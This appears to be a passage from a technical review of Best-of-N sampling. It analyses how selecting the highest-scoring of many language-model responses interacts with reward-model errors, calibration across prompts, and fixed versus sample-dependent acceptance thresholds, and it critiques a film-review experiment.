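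These results describe very large N, which a practical system may never reach. Gui and colleagues simulated up to 512 samples. Within that range, Student's t errors with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom always produced a decline, but errors with 30 degrees of freedom did not, even though theory predicts an eventual decline. Best-of-N is also a fairly mild form of optimization. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that for a broad class of reward distributions, including some with heavy tails, the winner's score can grow no faster than a power of log N. This bound doesn't limit how much of the score is error.

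Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in existing reward models. They had Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model, and the scores looked approximately normal. They also searched for token sequences with exceptionally high scores, but the highest scores they found were modest. They tested scores rather than errors, but the results suggest that the errors have light tails too. However, a sample of 16,000 can't rule out a fault that affects one response in a million, and they expect errors to depend on quality in practice.

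### Evidence that more sampling can lower quality

Over-optimization occurs when the reward model's score keeps rising but true quality falls. Kwa and colleagues credit the concept to Gao, Schulman and Hilton, whose 2023 paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* made the rise and fall of true reward well known. According to *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), an imperfect reward model doesn't always produce this curve. Quality can also improve throughout, decline from the start, or decline and then recover.

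Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, bound how far Best-of-N can fall short of a better method of choosing responses. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most

$$\frac{C}{N} + \sqrt{N\varepsilon^2},$$

where ε² is the reward model's mean squared error over the language model's responses. C is large when the language model rarely produces the responses that the better method would choose, as on a hard prompt. Drawing more samples reduces the first term but increases the second. Best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was before selection, so the mean squared error among winners can be up to N times the ordinary figure. If the typical error is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, the second term is 0.2 at N = 16 and reaches 1 at N = 400, where the guarantee is worthless.

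Loss that grows like √N is a worst case. Huang and colleagues construct problems where this happens, but with independent normal errors, the amount by which the winner's score overstates its quality grows only like the square root of log N. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) defends Best-of-N by defining success as beating a rival response. By that measure, no method that relies on the same samples and scores can do better by more than a constant factor. But the paper's bound also contains a term for reward hacking that grows with N.

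In Huang and colleagues' experiments, whether Best-of-N improved accuracy depended on the reward model. They drew 8,192 responses per problem from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and returned the highest-scoring one. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with a single response when they used the weakest reward model, OASST, and raised it by 13.1% when they used the strongest, ArmoRM. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) also found that Best-of-N lost accuracy at large N on GSM8K and two other benchmarks.

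Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Through the Smoothing Lens*, found a similar contrast for harmlessness. They selected responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful output and used another language model to judge their true quality. With a weak reward model from the Safe RLHF project, the judge's scores fell at large N.

More training data helps, but with diminishing returns. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) trained reward models on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and used a trusted "gold" reward to measure the best improvement that selection achieved at any N. The improvement grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rises by only 40% across this 500-fold range.

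The newest measurements suggest that declines are uncommon with current reward models. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt. The tasks covered mathematics, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code. Few combinations showed a clear decline, and all of those were in code generation.

In a separate test with 256 answers per problem, four reward models showed no clear decline on mathematics when they could see both the question and the answer. When the researchers hid the question from one of them, accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, peaked at N = 4 and had fallen by 6 percentage points at N = 256. The 1% of answers it scored highest were less accurate than the average answer. The same reward model showed no clear decline on GSM8K without the question, so missing information doesn't always cause a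 decline.

These results don't show that a threshold of zero is safe. Gui and colleagues' method uses only the ranking of scores, so adding 5 to every score wouldn't change its result. It also averages over prompts, and a small group of hard prompts could behave differently. Many false acceptances can also occur while quality improves steadily. In the normal example, the winner's average true reward rises with every additional sample, so someone studying over-optimization would find nothing wrong. Yet at N = 40, more than two thirds of the winners would be unacceptable responses that pass.

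## When a fixed threshold survives selection

A fixed threshold keeps its meaning for every N if three conditions hold. The language model must draw its responses to a given prompt independently. The reward model must score each response without regard to the others. The scores must also have per-prompt calibration, which means that among responses to the same prompt that receive the same score, the share that is acceptable equals the probability the score implies. If a score of s implies a probability of σ(s), a score of zero means an even chance of being acceptable, and a score of 2.2 means a 90% chance.

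### Why winning adds no information

Take a response to prompt x with a score of s, and let a(s, x) be the share of acceptable responses among all those to x with that score. The response wins if its N − 1 rivals all score below s, which has probability $F(s)^{N-1}$. Because the rivals are independent of the response, this probability is the same whether or not the response is acceptable. Bayes' rule then gives

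$$P(\text{acceptable} \mid \text{score } s,\ \text{wins},\ x) = \frac{a(s,x)\,F(s)^{N-1}}{a(s,x)\,F(s)^{N-1} + \big(1-a(s,x)\big)F(s)^{N-1}} = a(s,x).$$

Once we know the prompt and the score, learning that the response won the selection for any given N tells us nothing more about its quality. Breaking ties at random doesn't change this, because the tie-break doesn't depend on quality.

With per-prompt calibration, a(s, x) equals σ(s), so a winner that scores 2.2 is acceptable 90% of the time, regardless of how many candidates it was chosen from. If a developer sets the threshold at t, passing winners are acceptable at least σ(t) of the time for every N. On any one prompt, this rate can only improve as N grows, because a larger N favours higher scores among the winners that pass. The average across prompts can still fall as hard prompts start to produce winners that only just pass, but not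 below σ(t).

This is consistent with the optimizer's curse, because selection makes high scores more common without changing the expected true reward at a given score. In the earlier example with normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring of 32 responses had an average score of 0.93 and an average true reward of −0.54. A single response that happened to score 0.93 would have the same expected true reward.

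Calibration requires scores to be right on average for responses with any given score, whereas the scores in that example were right on average for responses of any given quality. On that prompt, a response that scores zero has only an 8% chance of being acceptable, and a response needs a score of 2 to have an even chance. A threshold of 2 would therefore work for any N. But on an easier prompt, where true rewards average 1, a response has an even chance at a score of −1, so no single threshold marks an even chance on both prompts.

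### Independent samples and separate scores

Ordinary Best-of-N meets the independence condition because the system sends the same prompt to the language model N times. The condition fails if the system asks the model to revise its earlier responses or avoid repeating them.

The argument above considers one prompt at a time, so the samples need to be independent only once the prompt is fixed. It therefore applies even if some prompts are much harder than others. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) reports an example in which a small Llama model solved competition problems from the MATH dataset in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts at a problem would include a correct answer 96% of the time. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the 128 problems.

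An ordinary reward model also scores each response separately, but some selection rules combine the scores. In its Best-of-N experiments, *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* added up the scores of all solutions that reached the same final answer and chose the answer with the highest total. An answer's total depended on how many solutions reached it.

*StartLux-Decision* (Zhuang, Su and colleagues, 2026), a report on models that assign probabilities to possible decisions, proves a more general result that covers such rules. Selection preserves calibration if the probability is correct given all the information that determines which response the system returns. A selection rule can therefore use rivals' scores without losing calibration if the stated probability takes them into account. When the samples are independent and the reward model scores them separately, rivals' scores add no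 information about a response beyond what the prompt provides, so per-prompt calibration is enough.

### Calibration averaged over prompts is not enough

Developers often check calibration on responses pooled across many prompts, which can hide large differences between prompts. For example, suppose a reward model only passes or fails each response. On every prompt, it passes 90% of acceptable responses and 5% of unacceptable ones. Half the prompts are easy, and 90% of the responses to them are acceptable. The other half are hard, and only 2% are acceptable. If several responses pass, the system returns one of them at random.

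At N = 1, 94% of passing responses are acceptable, so the reward model is calibrated on average if the developer reads a pass as a 94% chance that the response is acceptable. But the share is 99% on easy prompts and 27% on hard ones. Out of 1,000 responses to hard prompts, 18 of the 20 acceptable ones pass, along with 49 of the 980 unacceptable ones, so 18 of the 67 passing responses are acceptable.

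| N | Easy prompts where a response passes | Hard prompts where a response passes | Share of passing winners from hard prompts | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81.5% | 6.7% | 8% | 94% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 24% | 20% | 85% |
| 8 | Over 99.9% | 43% | 30% | 78% |
| 32 | Over 99.9% | 89% | 47% | 65% |

Precision stays at 99% on easy prompts and 27% on hard ones for every N. Overall precision falls as N grows because hard prompts make up more of the prompts that get a response. With one sample, the reward model usually rejects the response to a hard prompt, and the system returns nothing. With 32 samples, at least one response passes on 89% of hard prompts, and the one returned is usually bad.

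Extra sampling raises the share of all prompts that get an acceptable response from 41% to 62%, but it also raises the share that get an unacceptable one from 3% to 33%. A developer who measured precision on single responses would expect about one in 16 returned responses to be unacceptable, but for users it would be about one in three.

### A win can be a sign of a hard prompt

Graded scores have the same problem. Suppose 30% of responses to an easy prompt score above some value s, but only 1% of responses to a hard prompt do. A response that scores s beats 31 other responses about once in 63,000 tries on the easy prompt, but 73% of the time on the hard one. A winner with that score therefore probably comes from the hard prompt, even if single responses with the same score usually come from the easy one.

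If we already know a response's score and the prompt's difficulty, a win adds no information about the response. If we know only the score, a win is evidence that the prompt is hard. Zhuang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. They assume that easier problems tend to produce higher scores, and that among responses with the same score, those to easier problems are at least as likely to be correct. Under these assumptions, the accuracy of winners with a given score can't rise as N grows.

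Zhuang and colleagues used a model with 9 billion parameters to estimate the probability that an answer was correct. Among single answers given a probability of 80% to 90%, 92% were correct, so the estimates were slightly too low. Accuracy in the same probability range fell to 78% among answers selected as the best of 32. They also sorted answers in this range by the average score of the competing answers, as a rough measure of how easy the problem was. Accuracy was 75.6% in the hardest third of this scale, 93.4% in the middle third and 98.3% in the easiest.

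The result held across models. The researchers calibrated the scores on single answers, but at N = 16 the winners were less accurate than their scores implied in 111 of 113 pairings of an answering model with a scoring model. They also set thresholds on single answers to keep the error rate among accepted answers below 5%. With winners of 16, the error rate exceeded 5% in 44 of 67 pairings. Most of the tasks were arithmetic and reasoning problems with checkable answers, so the results don't directly measure what annotators would accept, but the mechanism doesn't depend on the type of label.

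A strict threshold can hide miscalibration caused by selection. *Certified by Abstention* (2026) set thresholds on single chains of reasoning and applied them to Best-of-N winners. The error rate among accepted winners rose with N, but errors exceeded the intended limit in at most 5.6% of 1,000 random splits of the data, because most of the thresholds accepted nothing. A developer can detect this miscalibration by measuring calibration on the winners alone, as *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) does alongside its measure for single responses.

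### A ceiling that more samples can't raise

On a single hard prompt, extra samples make it more likely that some response passes, but they don't make a pass from a pass/fail reward model any more reliable. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* uses this to derive a limit on Best-of-N. Let p be the share of responses that are acceptable, α the share of unacceptable responses that pass, and β the share of acceptable responses that fail. If α or β leaves any chance of a pass, some response will almost certainly pass when N is large enough, and the probability that the system returns an acceptable response approaches

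$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta) + (1-p)\alpha}.$$

If α is zero, the limit is 1, provided that some acceptable responses pass. Failing other acceptable responses then only means that the system needs more samples. If α is above zero, the limit is below 1. The paper concludes that false positives cap performance, while false negatives "merely" delay it.

That conclusion is too strong when both errors occur, because false negatives also lower the ceiling. On the hard prompts above, with α at 5%, the ceiling is 29% if every acceptable response passes, 27% if a tenth of them fail, and 17% if half fail. But the paper's advice to reduce false positives first is sound for hard prompts. Eliminating false negatives would raise the ceiling only from 27% to 29%, while cutting α from 5% to 0.2% with β still at 10% would raise it to 90%.

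Current methods may be far from that level. The paper's training method reduced the share of incorrect reasoning steps that a model accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, but it also raised the share of correct steps that the model rejected from 4.3% to 12.7%. If these rates applied to whole responses on a prompt where 2% are acceptable, the ceiling would rise only from 2.7% to 3.6%.

The formula needs two adjustments for real reward models. Graded scores let the system choose among the responses that pass. Iyengar proves that as N grows, the probability of returning a correct answer then approaches the precision at the very top of the score range, which can be higher or lower than the average precision of all passing answers. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the answer with the highest combined score from a group of verifiers was correct 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% for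 a random pick among answers that language-model judges accepted. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the highest-scoring answer was correct only about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% when picking among answers that a single judge call accepted.

The share of unacceptable responses that pass, α, can also vary from prompt to prompt. Iyengar found that a verifier of software patches was more lenient on easy problems. If a reward model is stricter on hard prompts, the ceiling on those prompts will be higher than in the example. Lowering α from 5% to 1% on hard prompts alone would raise their ceiling from 27% to 65%. Forecasts that ignore this kind of variation can overestimate the benefit of repeated judging. On GPQA at N = 64, a forecast that used the same judge error rates for every question predicted that judging each answer nine times instead of once would raise accuracy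 by 10.0 percentage points. Accuracy actually rose by 4.8 points, and a forecast that used each question's own error rates predicted 4.6.

### Good average accuracy can hide errors at the top

Treating each prompt separately doesn't help if the scores are wrong for the very responses that selection favors. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows how this can happen even when a model is accurate on average. It studies analysts who fit a model to past outcomes, choose the decisions with the best predicted outcomes, and then use a model to estimate how much those decisions will help.

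Their simplest example is a treatment whose strength ranges from 0 to 1. Suppose the true benefit rises steadily from 0 to 1 as the strength increases to 0.99, then drops to 0 at full strength. An analyst fits a straight line to data spread evenly over the whole range. The line's typical error is only 0.06, because just 1% of the data lies beyond the peak. But the line predicts the highest benefit, 0.995, at full strength, where the true benefit is 0. Fitting a second line to new data doesn't expose the error, because it is the same as the first.

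Best-of-N would reach this region gradually. Suppose a system draws N strengths at random and keeps the one with the highest prediction. The predicted and true benefits would then average:

| N | Predicted benefit | True benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 32 | 0.96 | 0.83 |
| 512 | 0.99 | 0.19 |

In a test at N = 32, selection would seem to work well, with only a modest overstatement. But by N = 512, most selected responses fall in the small region where the line fails.

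A straight line is the wrong shape here, but a model that could represent the truth can fail in the same way. In a second example from Bastani and colleagues, an agency can send refugees to city A or city B. A personal characteristic affects their chances of finding work equally in both cities, so the choice of city makes no difference. Almost all past refugees went to B, so the data contain little evidence on whether the characteristic matters in both cities or only in B. Analysts usually apply regularization, which pulls a model's estimates toward small values to keep it from fitting noise. Here, regularization splits the effect evenly between the two explanations.

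Predictions for B are then accurate, but those for A include only half of the effect. People whose characteristic lowers their chances of finding work in B appear to have better prospects in A. The analyst assigns them to A and reports a benefit that doesn't exist. A new sample leads to nearly the same mistake, because regularization pushes the estimates the same way each time. In a more realistic simulation of refugee resettlement, where no assignment could raise employment, the standard methods still produced estimated gains of about 60%.

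Bastani and colleagues describe the models in both examples as accurate, stable and well calibrated. That is true on average over the historical data, but the models aren't calibrated at the scores or decisions that selection favours. The examples are therefore consistent with the argument about winners, and they show that a developer can't confirm the argument's calibration condition with an average over ordinary data.

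### What this means for the outside option

A correctly specified and perfectly estimated outside-option model would meet the condition. Each score would equal the response's true normalized reward, so any winner scoring above zero would be acceptable, regardless of how many responses it was chosen from. A new annotator would also accept the winner with probability σ(R) for every N, because the selection did not depend on that annotator's noise.

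A fixed threshold can fail even when the theory of how annotators choose is correct. In Rho and Lee's experiment, the simulated annotators followed the outside-option logit exactly, with the value of rejection fixed at zero, yet 210 of the 387 unacceptable winners at N = 32 passed a threshold of zero. Since the choice model was correct, the false acceptances came from errors in the network's estimates.

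Those estimates came from 10,000 menus of two responses each. At N = 32, half of all winners come from the top 2.1% of responses to their prompt. Only about 430 of the 20,000 training responses would fall in that range, with at most two per prompt. If one prompt in 20 is hard, only about 21 of the 430 would belong to hard prompts, and an acceptance rate estimated from 21 yes-or-no labels could have a standard error of 11 percentage points. At N = 512, the range narrows to the top 0.14%, which would contain about 27 training responses across all prompts.

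The network can compensate by generalizing from responses with lower scores, as the straight line did from weaker treatments. This works if the same features still indicate quality at the top of the range. Limited data can also pull estimates for unusual prompts toward typical values. Suppose the average normalized reward across all prompts is 1, and responses to an unfamiliar hard prompt average −2. If the network's estimates for that prompt fall halfway between the two, they average −0.5, and every response scores 1.5 too high.

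Training doesn't rule out such errors. At most, it ensures that predicted and observed acceptance rates match over the whole dataset, and the pass/fail example shows that such calibration, averaged over prompts, is not enough.

A defender of the outside option could reply that it already handles hard prompts, because the rejection level C(x) varies by prompt. But C(x) adjusts the standard and leaves the estimation error in place. If e is the error, the estimated reward of a response is

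$$\hat R = V - C(x) + e.$$

Raising C(x) by 1 lowers the true and estimated rewards of every response by 1 and doesn't change the error e. Best-of-N still favours responses with large positive errors, and fewer of the other responses are acceptable. In the normal example, false acceptances peak at about 69% whether rewards average −2 because the responses are poor or because annotators have a high standard for that prompt. The network also has to learn C(x) from rejections, and if it underestimates C(x) by 0.5, every response to that prompt scores 0.5 too high.

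A better reply is that the network takes the prompt as input, so it can learn to recognise hard prompts and score their responses lower. In the pass/fail example, a network that recognised the two kinds of prompt could replace each pass with the log-odds that the response is acceptable, which are 5.1 on an easy prompt and −1.0 on a hard one. With a threshold of zero, the system would return nothing on hard prompts, and precision would be 99% for every N. Coverage at N = 32 would fall from 95% to 50%.

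This would be a benefit of training on rejections, but it would come from better calibration rather than from C(x), which could be the same for both kinds of prompt. The network would have to learn how often a particular language model succeeds on each kind of prompt, and that rate changes when the developer replaces the language model. Iyengar tested 19 reward models on answers to MATH-500 from a larger and a smaller Llama model. For 16 of them, the larger model's incorrect answers passed a fixed threshold more often than the smaller model's. The difference disappeared when Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each language model's correct answers passed. Even a zero that holds for every N with one language model may therefore need recalibrating for the next.

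## Raising the threshold with the number of samples

If a threshold of zero is unreliable when N is large, a developer could require a higher score as N grows. Rho and Lee propose this in a method they call "best of mini-N in-loop". The method also uses early stopping, so the system can return an answer before it has drawn every sample, or return no answer.

### Batches, early exit and abstention

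The method splits a budget of N samples into L batches of n. The system draws a batch, scores it and compares the best response so far with a threshold. If that response passes, the system returns it and stops. Otherwise it draws another batch. If nothing has passed after the last batch, the system either returns the best response anyway or abstains, depending on which the developer has chosen.

Rho and Lee's "inference accelerator" setting keeps the threshold at zero and saves time by stopping as soon as a response scores as acceptable. Their "alignment guardrail" setting raises the threshold with the number of samples drawn so far. With 32 samples in two batches of 16, the system would apply the threshold for N = 16 after the first batch and the threshold for N = 32 after the second.

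Other adaptive methods stop when another sample isn't worth its cost, whether or not the current best response is acceptable. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, treat each sample as a box that costs c to open and contains a random reward r. If the distribution of rewards is known, the best policy is to keep drawing until a response scores at least τ, where

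$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(r-\tau,\,0)\big] = c.$$

At that level, the expected gain from one more sample equals its cost. The level doesn't rise with the number of samples already drawn, but it depends on the prompt. In the earlier normal example, scores on the hard prompt have a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. If a sample costs 0.05, the system should stop at a score of about 0. On an easier prompt with a mean of 1, it should stop at about 3. The lower threshold is efficient because few samples on the hard prompt score above 0, but a response that passes it is acceptable only about 18% of the time.

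In practice, the system has to estimate the distribution as samples arrive. On two datasets of prompts, Kalayci and colleagues matched the reward of ordinary Best-of-N with 15–35% fewer samples. Jacobson and colleagues allow at most two batches and lower the stopping level if the first is slow, since that suggests the second will be slow too. Lowering the level makes sense for deciding whether to keep sampling, but a user's standard for a good answer doesn't fall when sampling is slow.

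Adaptive sampling can even make false acceptances more common, because it tends to send more samples to hard prompts. *ABoN* (Raman, Asi and Kale, 2025) gives an example with two prompts and 50 samples. Each sample earns a reward of 1 with probability 95% on the easy prompt and 5% on the hard one, and otherwise earns 0. If each prompt gets 25 samples, the hard prompt has a 72% chance of at least one reward of 1. If each prompt instead gets 10 samples and the other 30 go to whichever prompt still has no reward of 1, that chance rises to 87%. This is an improvement if the rewards are accurate, but if the hard prompt's rewards of 1 are scoring errors, the extra samples only produce more false acceptances. A threshold that rises with N would counteract this.

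### How the threshold rises

Rho and Lee calibrate the threshold on hard prompts, where false acceptances are most likely. To find these prompts, they generate many responses to each candidate prompt and count how many the reward model scores above zero. They then use a binomial test to calculate the probability of a count that low if 5% of all responses to the prompt scored above zero. They classify the prompt as hard if this probability is below 1%.

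The experiment used 150 responses per prompt. If the true rate of responses scoring above zero is 5%, the chance that at most one of the 150 does so is 0.4%, and the chance that at most two do is 1.8%. A prompt therefore counted as hard only if no more than one of its responses scored above zero.

Rho and Lee pool the scores of all responses to the hard prompts. Let F(s) be the share of pooled scores at or below s. If the scores of N responses are independent draws from this pool, the highest is at or below s with probability $F(s)^N$. They choose the threshold $\tau_N$ so that

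$$F(\tau_N)^N = F(0), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \tau_N = F^{-1}\big(F(0)^{1/N}\big).$$

They also never let the threshold fall below zero. Under this rule, the best of N responses passes $\tau_N$ exactly as often as a single response passes zero.

The formula is the same as the Šidák correction, a standard method for running many statistical tests at once. A researcher who tests enough true null hypotheses will reject some of them by chance. To keep the chance of at least one false rejection at α across N independent tests, the researcher performs each test at the level

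$$1-(1-\alpha)^{1/N}.$$

Here, the null hypothesis is that a response is unacceptable, a pass rejects that hypothesis, and α is 1 − F(0). If 5% of single responses pass a threshold of zero, 1.3% pass the threshold for N = 4, 0.32% pass the threshold for N = 16, and 0.16% pass the threshold for N = 32.

Rho and Lee's own baseline must have been much lower than 5%. No hard prompt had more than one score above zero in 150, so F(0) was at least 149/150 and the baseline was at most 0.67%. At most about one pooled response in 4,800 therefore exceeded their threshold for N = 32.

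### The rule limits passes, not errors

Rho and Lee describe F(0) as a baseline level of reliability, but F depends only on the reward model's scores. Suppose that 5% of pooled responses score above zero. If none of these are acceptable, the rule cuts false acceptances at N = 32 from 81% of hard prompts to 5%. If all of them are acceptable, the rule instead withholds acceptable responses on 76% of hard prompts. The rule sets the same threshold in both cases because F is the same.

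Even on prompts where almost every response is unacceptable, the rule doesn't keep the reliability of a passing response constant as N grows. In the normal example, a response needs a score of 2 to have an even chance of being acceptable, whatever N is. The rule's threshold is below 2 when N is small and above 2 when N is large.

| N | Threshold under the rule | Chance that a response exactly at the threshold is acceptable |
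|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8% |
| 4 | 0.90 | 22% |
| 32 | 1.96 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 3.33 | 83% |

At N = 32, the rule happens to come close to the right threshold. It cuts false acceptances on this prompt from more than two thirds of attempts to about 3%, and raises the share of passing responses that are acceptable from about a quarter to 60%. Coverage falls from 93% to 8%, which is appropriate when the language model can rarely answer the prompt. But at N = 4 the rule is still much too lenient, and at N = 1,000 it is stricter than an even-chance standard requires.

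Raising the threshold improves precision only if high scores are better evidence of quality than low ones. Suppose the passing responses in the earlier pass/fail example had graded scores, but those scores followed the same distribution for acceptable and unacceptable responses, on both easy and hard prompts. Raising the threshold would then remove the same fraction of acceptable and unacceptable responses.

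| | Coverage, easy prompts | Coverage, hard prompts | Overall coverage | Overall precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sample, threshold at zero | 81.5% | 6.7% | 44% | 94% |
| 32 samples, threshold at zero | Over 99.9% | 89% | 95% | 65% |
| 32 samples, raised threshold | 57% | 6.7% | 32% | 92% |

The raised threshold restores most of the overall precision by withholding responses to hard prompts. But a passing response to a hard prompt is still acceptable only 27% of the time, and drawing one sample with the threshold at zero would have done better on both measures. Where high scores are uninformative, a developer should reduce N instead of raising the threshold. Gui and colleagues propose using labelled outcomes to measure the quality of the highest-scoring responses, choosing a limit on N for each combination of task and reward model, and checking on separate data that the limit helps.

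### Prompts that escape calibration

Rho and Lee use the reward model itself to identify hard prompts, so the test can miss the prompts on which the reward model is most mistaken. If the language model can't give an acceptable response to a prompt, any score above zero is a mistake. The larger the share of responses with such scores, the less likely the prompt is to enter the pool.

| Share of responses scored above zero by mistake | Chance that the test classifies the prompt as hard |
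|---|---|
| 1% | 56% |
| 2% | 20% |
| 5% | 0.4% |
| 10% | About 2 in a million |

If a prompt has a 5% error rate per sample at a threshold of zero, drawing 32 samples produces a false acceptance 81% of the time. Calibration should include such prompts, but the test almost always excludes them. The resulting threshold may still be high enough to help, but the formula no longer limits the chance of a false acceptance on those prompts.

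The prompts in the pool can also look safer than they are, because Rho and Lee use the same 150 responses to decide whether a prompt is hard and to estimate F. A prompt with a true pass rate of 2% should have about three passes in 150 responses, but it enters the pool only if it has at most one, so it contributes a pass rate of no more than 0.67%. This is another form of the optimizer's curse, and a developer can avoid it by estimating F from new responses to the selected prompts.

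The higher thresholds depend on only a few scores. The threshold for N = 32 lies near the level that one in 32 of the pool's positive scores exceeds, and each hard prompt supplies at most one positive score. If 64 prompts qualified, the pool would contain 9,600 scores but at most 64 positive ones, so only about two responses would score above the threshold. Even if all 500 of Rho and Lee's candidate prompts had qualified, only about 16 would. One or two unusual responses could therefore move the threshold far. Those responses might also be good ones that the language model produced by luck, in which case the threshold would rise to exclude the kind of response the system should return.

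Pooling also hides differences between hard prompts. With a 5% baseline, the threshold for N = 32 lets 0.16% of pooled responses pass. If one prompt in ten accounts for all of these passes, 1.6% of the responses to that prompt pass, and 32 samples produce at least one pass 40% of the time. The other nine prompts produce none, so the average is 4%. This is below the 5% target, as we would expect from a Šidák correction when errors tend to occur together, but it doesn't protect a user who sends the prompt with the 40% rate.

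A developer could try to estimate F separately for each prompt. Raman and colleagues do this from a small first batch to decide how many more samples each prompt should get. They found that the score distributions were smooth and easy to learn across the language models and reward models they examined. But estimating a typical gain from more sampling is much easier than locating a score that one response in 600 exceeds. A first batch of 16 would rarely contain such a response, so the threshold would depend on an assumption about the shape of the distribution's tail.

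Applying Rho and Lee's formula to each prompt separately would also limit the benefit of sampling. Drawing more samples could improve the response that the system returns, but it couldn't increase coverage, because the chance that at least one response passes would stay at its single-sample level on every prompt. Calibrating on hard prompts alone partly avoids this, since easy prompts produce more high scores.

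### Repeated checks add up

The formula for $\tau_N$ assumes that the system checks the winner once, after drawing all N samples. Best of mini-N in-loop instead runs a check after every batch, and each check is another chance for a false acceptance.

The total follows directly from the rule. Suppose that the scores are independent draws from the pool. Because the thresholds rise, the system returns nothing only if every response in the first batch scores at or below $\tau_n$, every response in the second scores at or below $\tau_{2n}$, and so on. A response in batch l stays at or below its threshold with probability

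$$F(\tau_{ln}) = F(0)^{1/(ln)}.$$

Each batch contains n responses, so the probability that batch l produces no pass is $F(0)^{1/l}$. Multiplying over all L batches gives

$$P(\text{no pass}) = F(0)^{\,1+\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1L}.$$

Batch size cancels out, so the rate depends only on the number of checks. A 5% baseline rises to 7.4% with two batches, 10% with four, 13% with eight, and 19% if the system checks after each of 32 samples. A baseline of 0.67%, the highest that Rho and Lee's pool allows, rises to 1.0% with two batches.

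Medical researchers face the same problem when they analyse a clinical trial before it ends. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance of finding a significant difference between two equally good treatments when researchers test repeatedly at the 5% level. The chance is 8% with two tests, 14% with five and 19% with ten, and it approaches 100% as the number of tests grows.

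Trials correct for this by making each test stricter. *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* compares several methods for a trial with five evenly spaced analyses. The Pocock method requires a p-value below about 0.016 at every analysis, instead of the usual 0.05. The O'Brien-Fleming method is very strict at first and relaxes to about 0.04 at the final analysis. Rho and Lee's thresholds, by contrast, are most lenient after the first batch. With a 5% baseline, that batch alone uses up the whole 5% allowance.

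A simple correction is to use $\tau_N$, the threshold for the full budget, at every check. The system then returns a response exactly when at least one of the N samples would score above $\tau_N$, so the chance of a pass is 1 − F(0) however many batches there are. Like the Pocock method, this keeps one cutoff throughout. It is somewhat slower because fewer responses pass early. It also leaves F unchanged, so it restores the intended pass rate only for prompts like those in the pool.

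### The film-review experiment

Rho and Lee tested their method on a task where the language model had to continue a film review so that it sounded positive. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 270M, a very small language model from Google, on 10,000 positive reviews from IMDB. They used 12,000 negative reviews as prompts and generated two continuations of each.

Rho and Lee used a sentiment classifier to define the true reward. If the classifier gave a continuation probability p of being positive, its true reward was 2(p − 0.5), which ranges from −1 to 1. Continuations with a true reward above zero were acceptable. They trained the reward model on 10,000 choices by simulated annotators, who followed the outside-option logit with rejection worth zero.

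Calibration on hard prompts produced the following thresholds.

| N | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.260 |
| 8 | 0.380 |
| 12 | 0.517 |
| 16 | 0.599 |
| 20 | 0.659 |
| 24 | 0.698 |
| 28 | 0.727 |
| 32 | 0.748 |

With plain Best-of-N and a threshold of zero, false acceptances doubled between N = 1 and N = 32, although the winners' average true reward also rose. Rho and Lee then compared Best-of-32 with both settings of their method, each run with two batches of 16. In the table, recall is the share of acceptable winners that pass.

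| | Acceptable winners that pass | Unacceptable winners that pass | False positive rate | Recall | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32, threshold at zero | 1,539 of 1,613 | 210 of 387 | 54% | 95.4% | 88.0% | 87% |
| Two batches, threshold at zero | 1,510 of 1,583 | 225 of 417 | 54% | 95.4% | 87.0% | 87% |
| Two batches, raised threshold | 1,053 of 1,601 | 63 of 399 | 15.8% | 65.7% | 94.3% | 56% |

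Rho and Lee say they tested on 1,000 prompts, but the counts for each method add up to 2,000. The percentages could still be right, for instance if they ran every prompt twice, but the results would then be less certain than results from 2,000 different prompts.

The raised threshold reduced false acceptances by 70%, from 210 to 63. Some of this reduction came from returning fewer responses, as the number of passing winners fell from 1,749 to 1,116. Withholding the same number at random would have reduced false acceptances to about 134. The further drop to 63 occurred because the threshold rejected unacceptable winners at a higher rate than acceptable ones. The share of returned responses that were unacceptable fell from 12% to 5.7%.

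Rho and Lee call the loss of quality negligible because the average true reward fell only from 0.486 to 0.466. That average probably includes winners that the system would withhold, since removing so many unacceptable responses should have raised the average of those it returned. It therefore doesn't reflect the main drawback, that the system withheld 548 acceptable winners instead of 74. Compared with Best-of-32 at a threshold of zero, the system returned 147 fewer unacceptable responses and 486 fewer acceptable ones, or 3.3 good responses lost for every bad one avoided. If abstaining neither helps nor harms, the raised threshold is worthwhile only when a bad response does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a good one does good. That may well be true for medical information, but not for suggesting a film review.

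Many acceptable winners failed because the thresholds were close to the top of the scale. True reward cannot exceed 1, and the average winner's was 0.486, so a typical winner would have failed the checks at both 0.599 and 0.748 even with perfect scoring.

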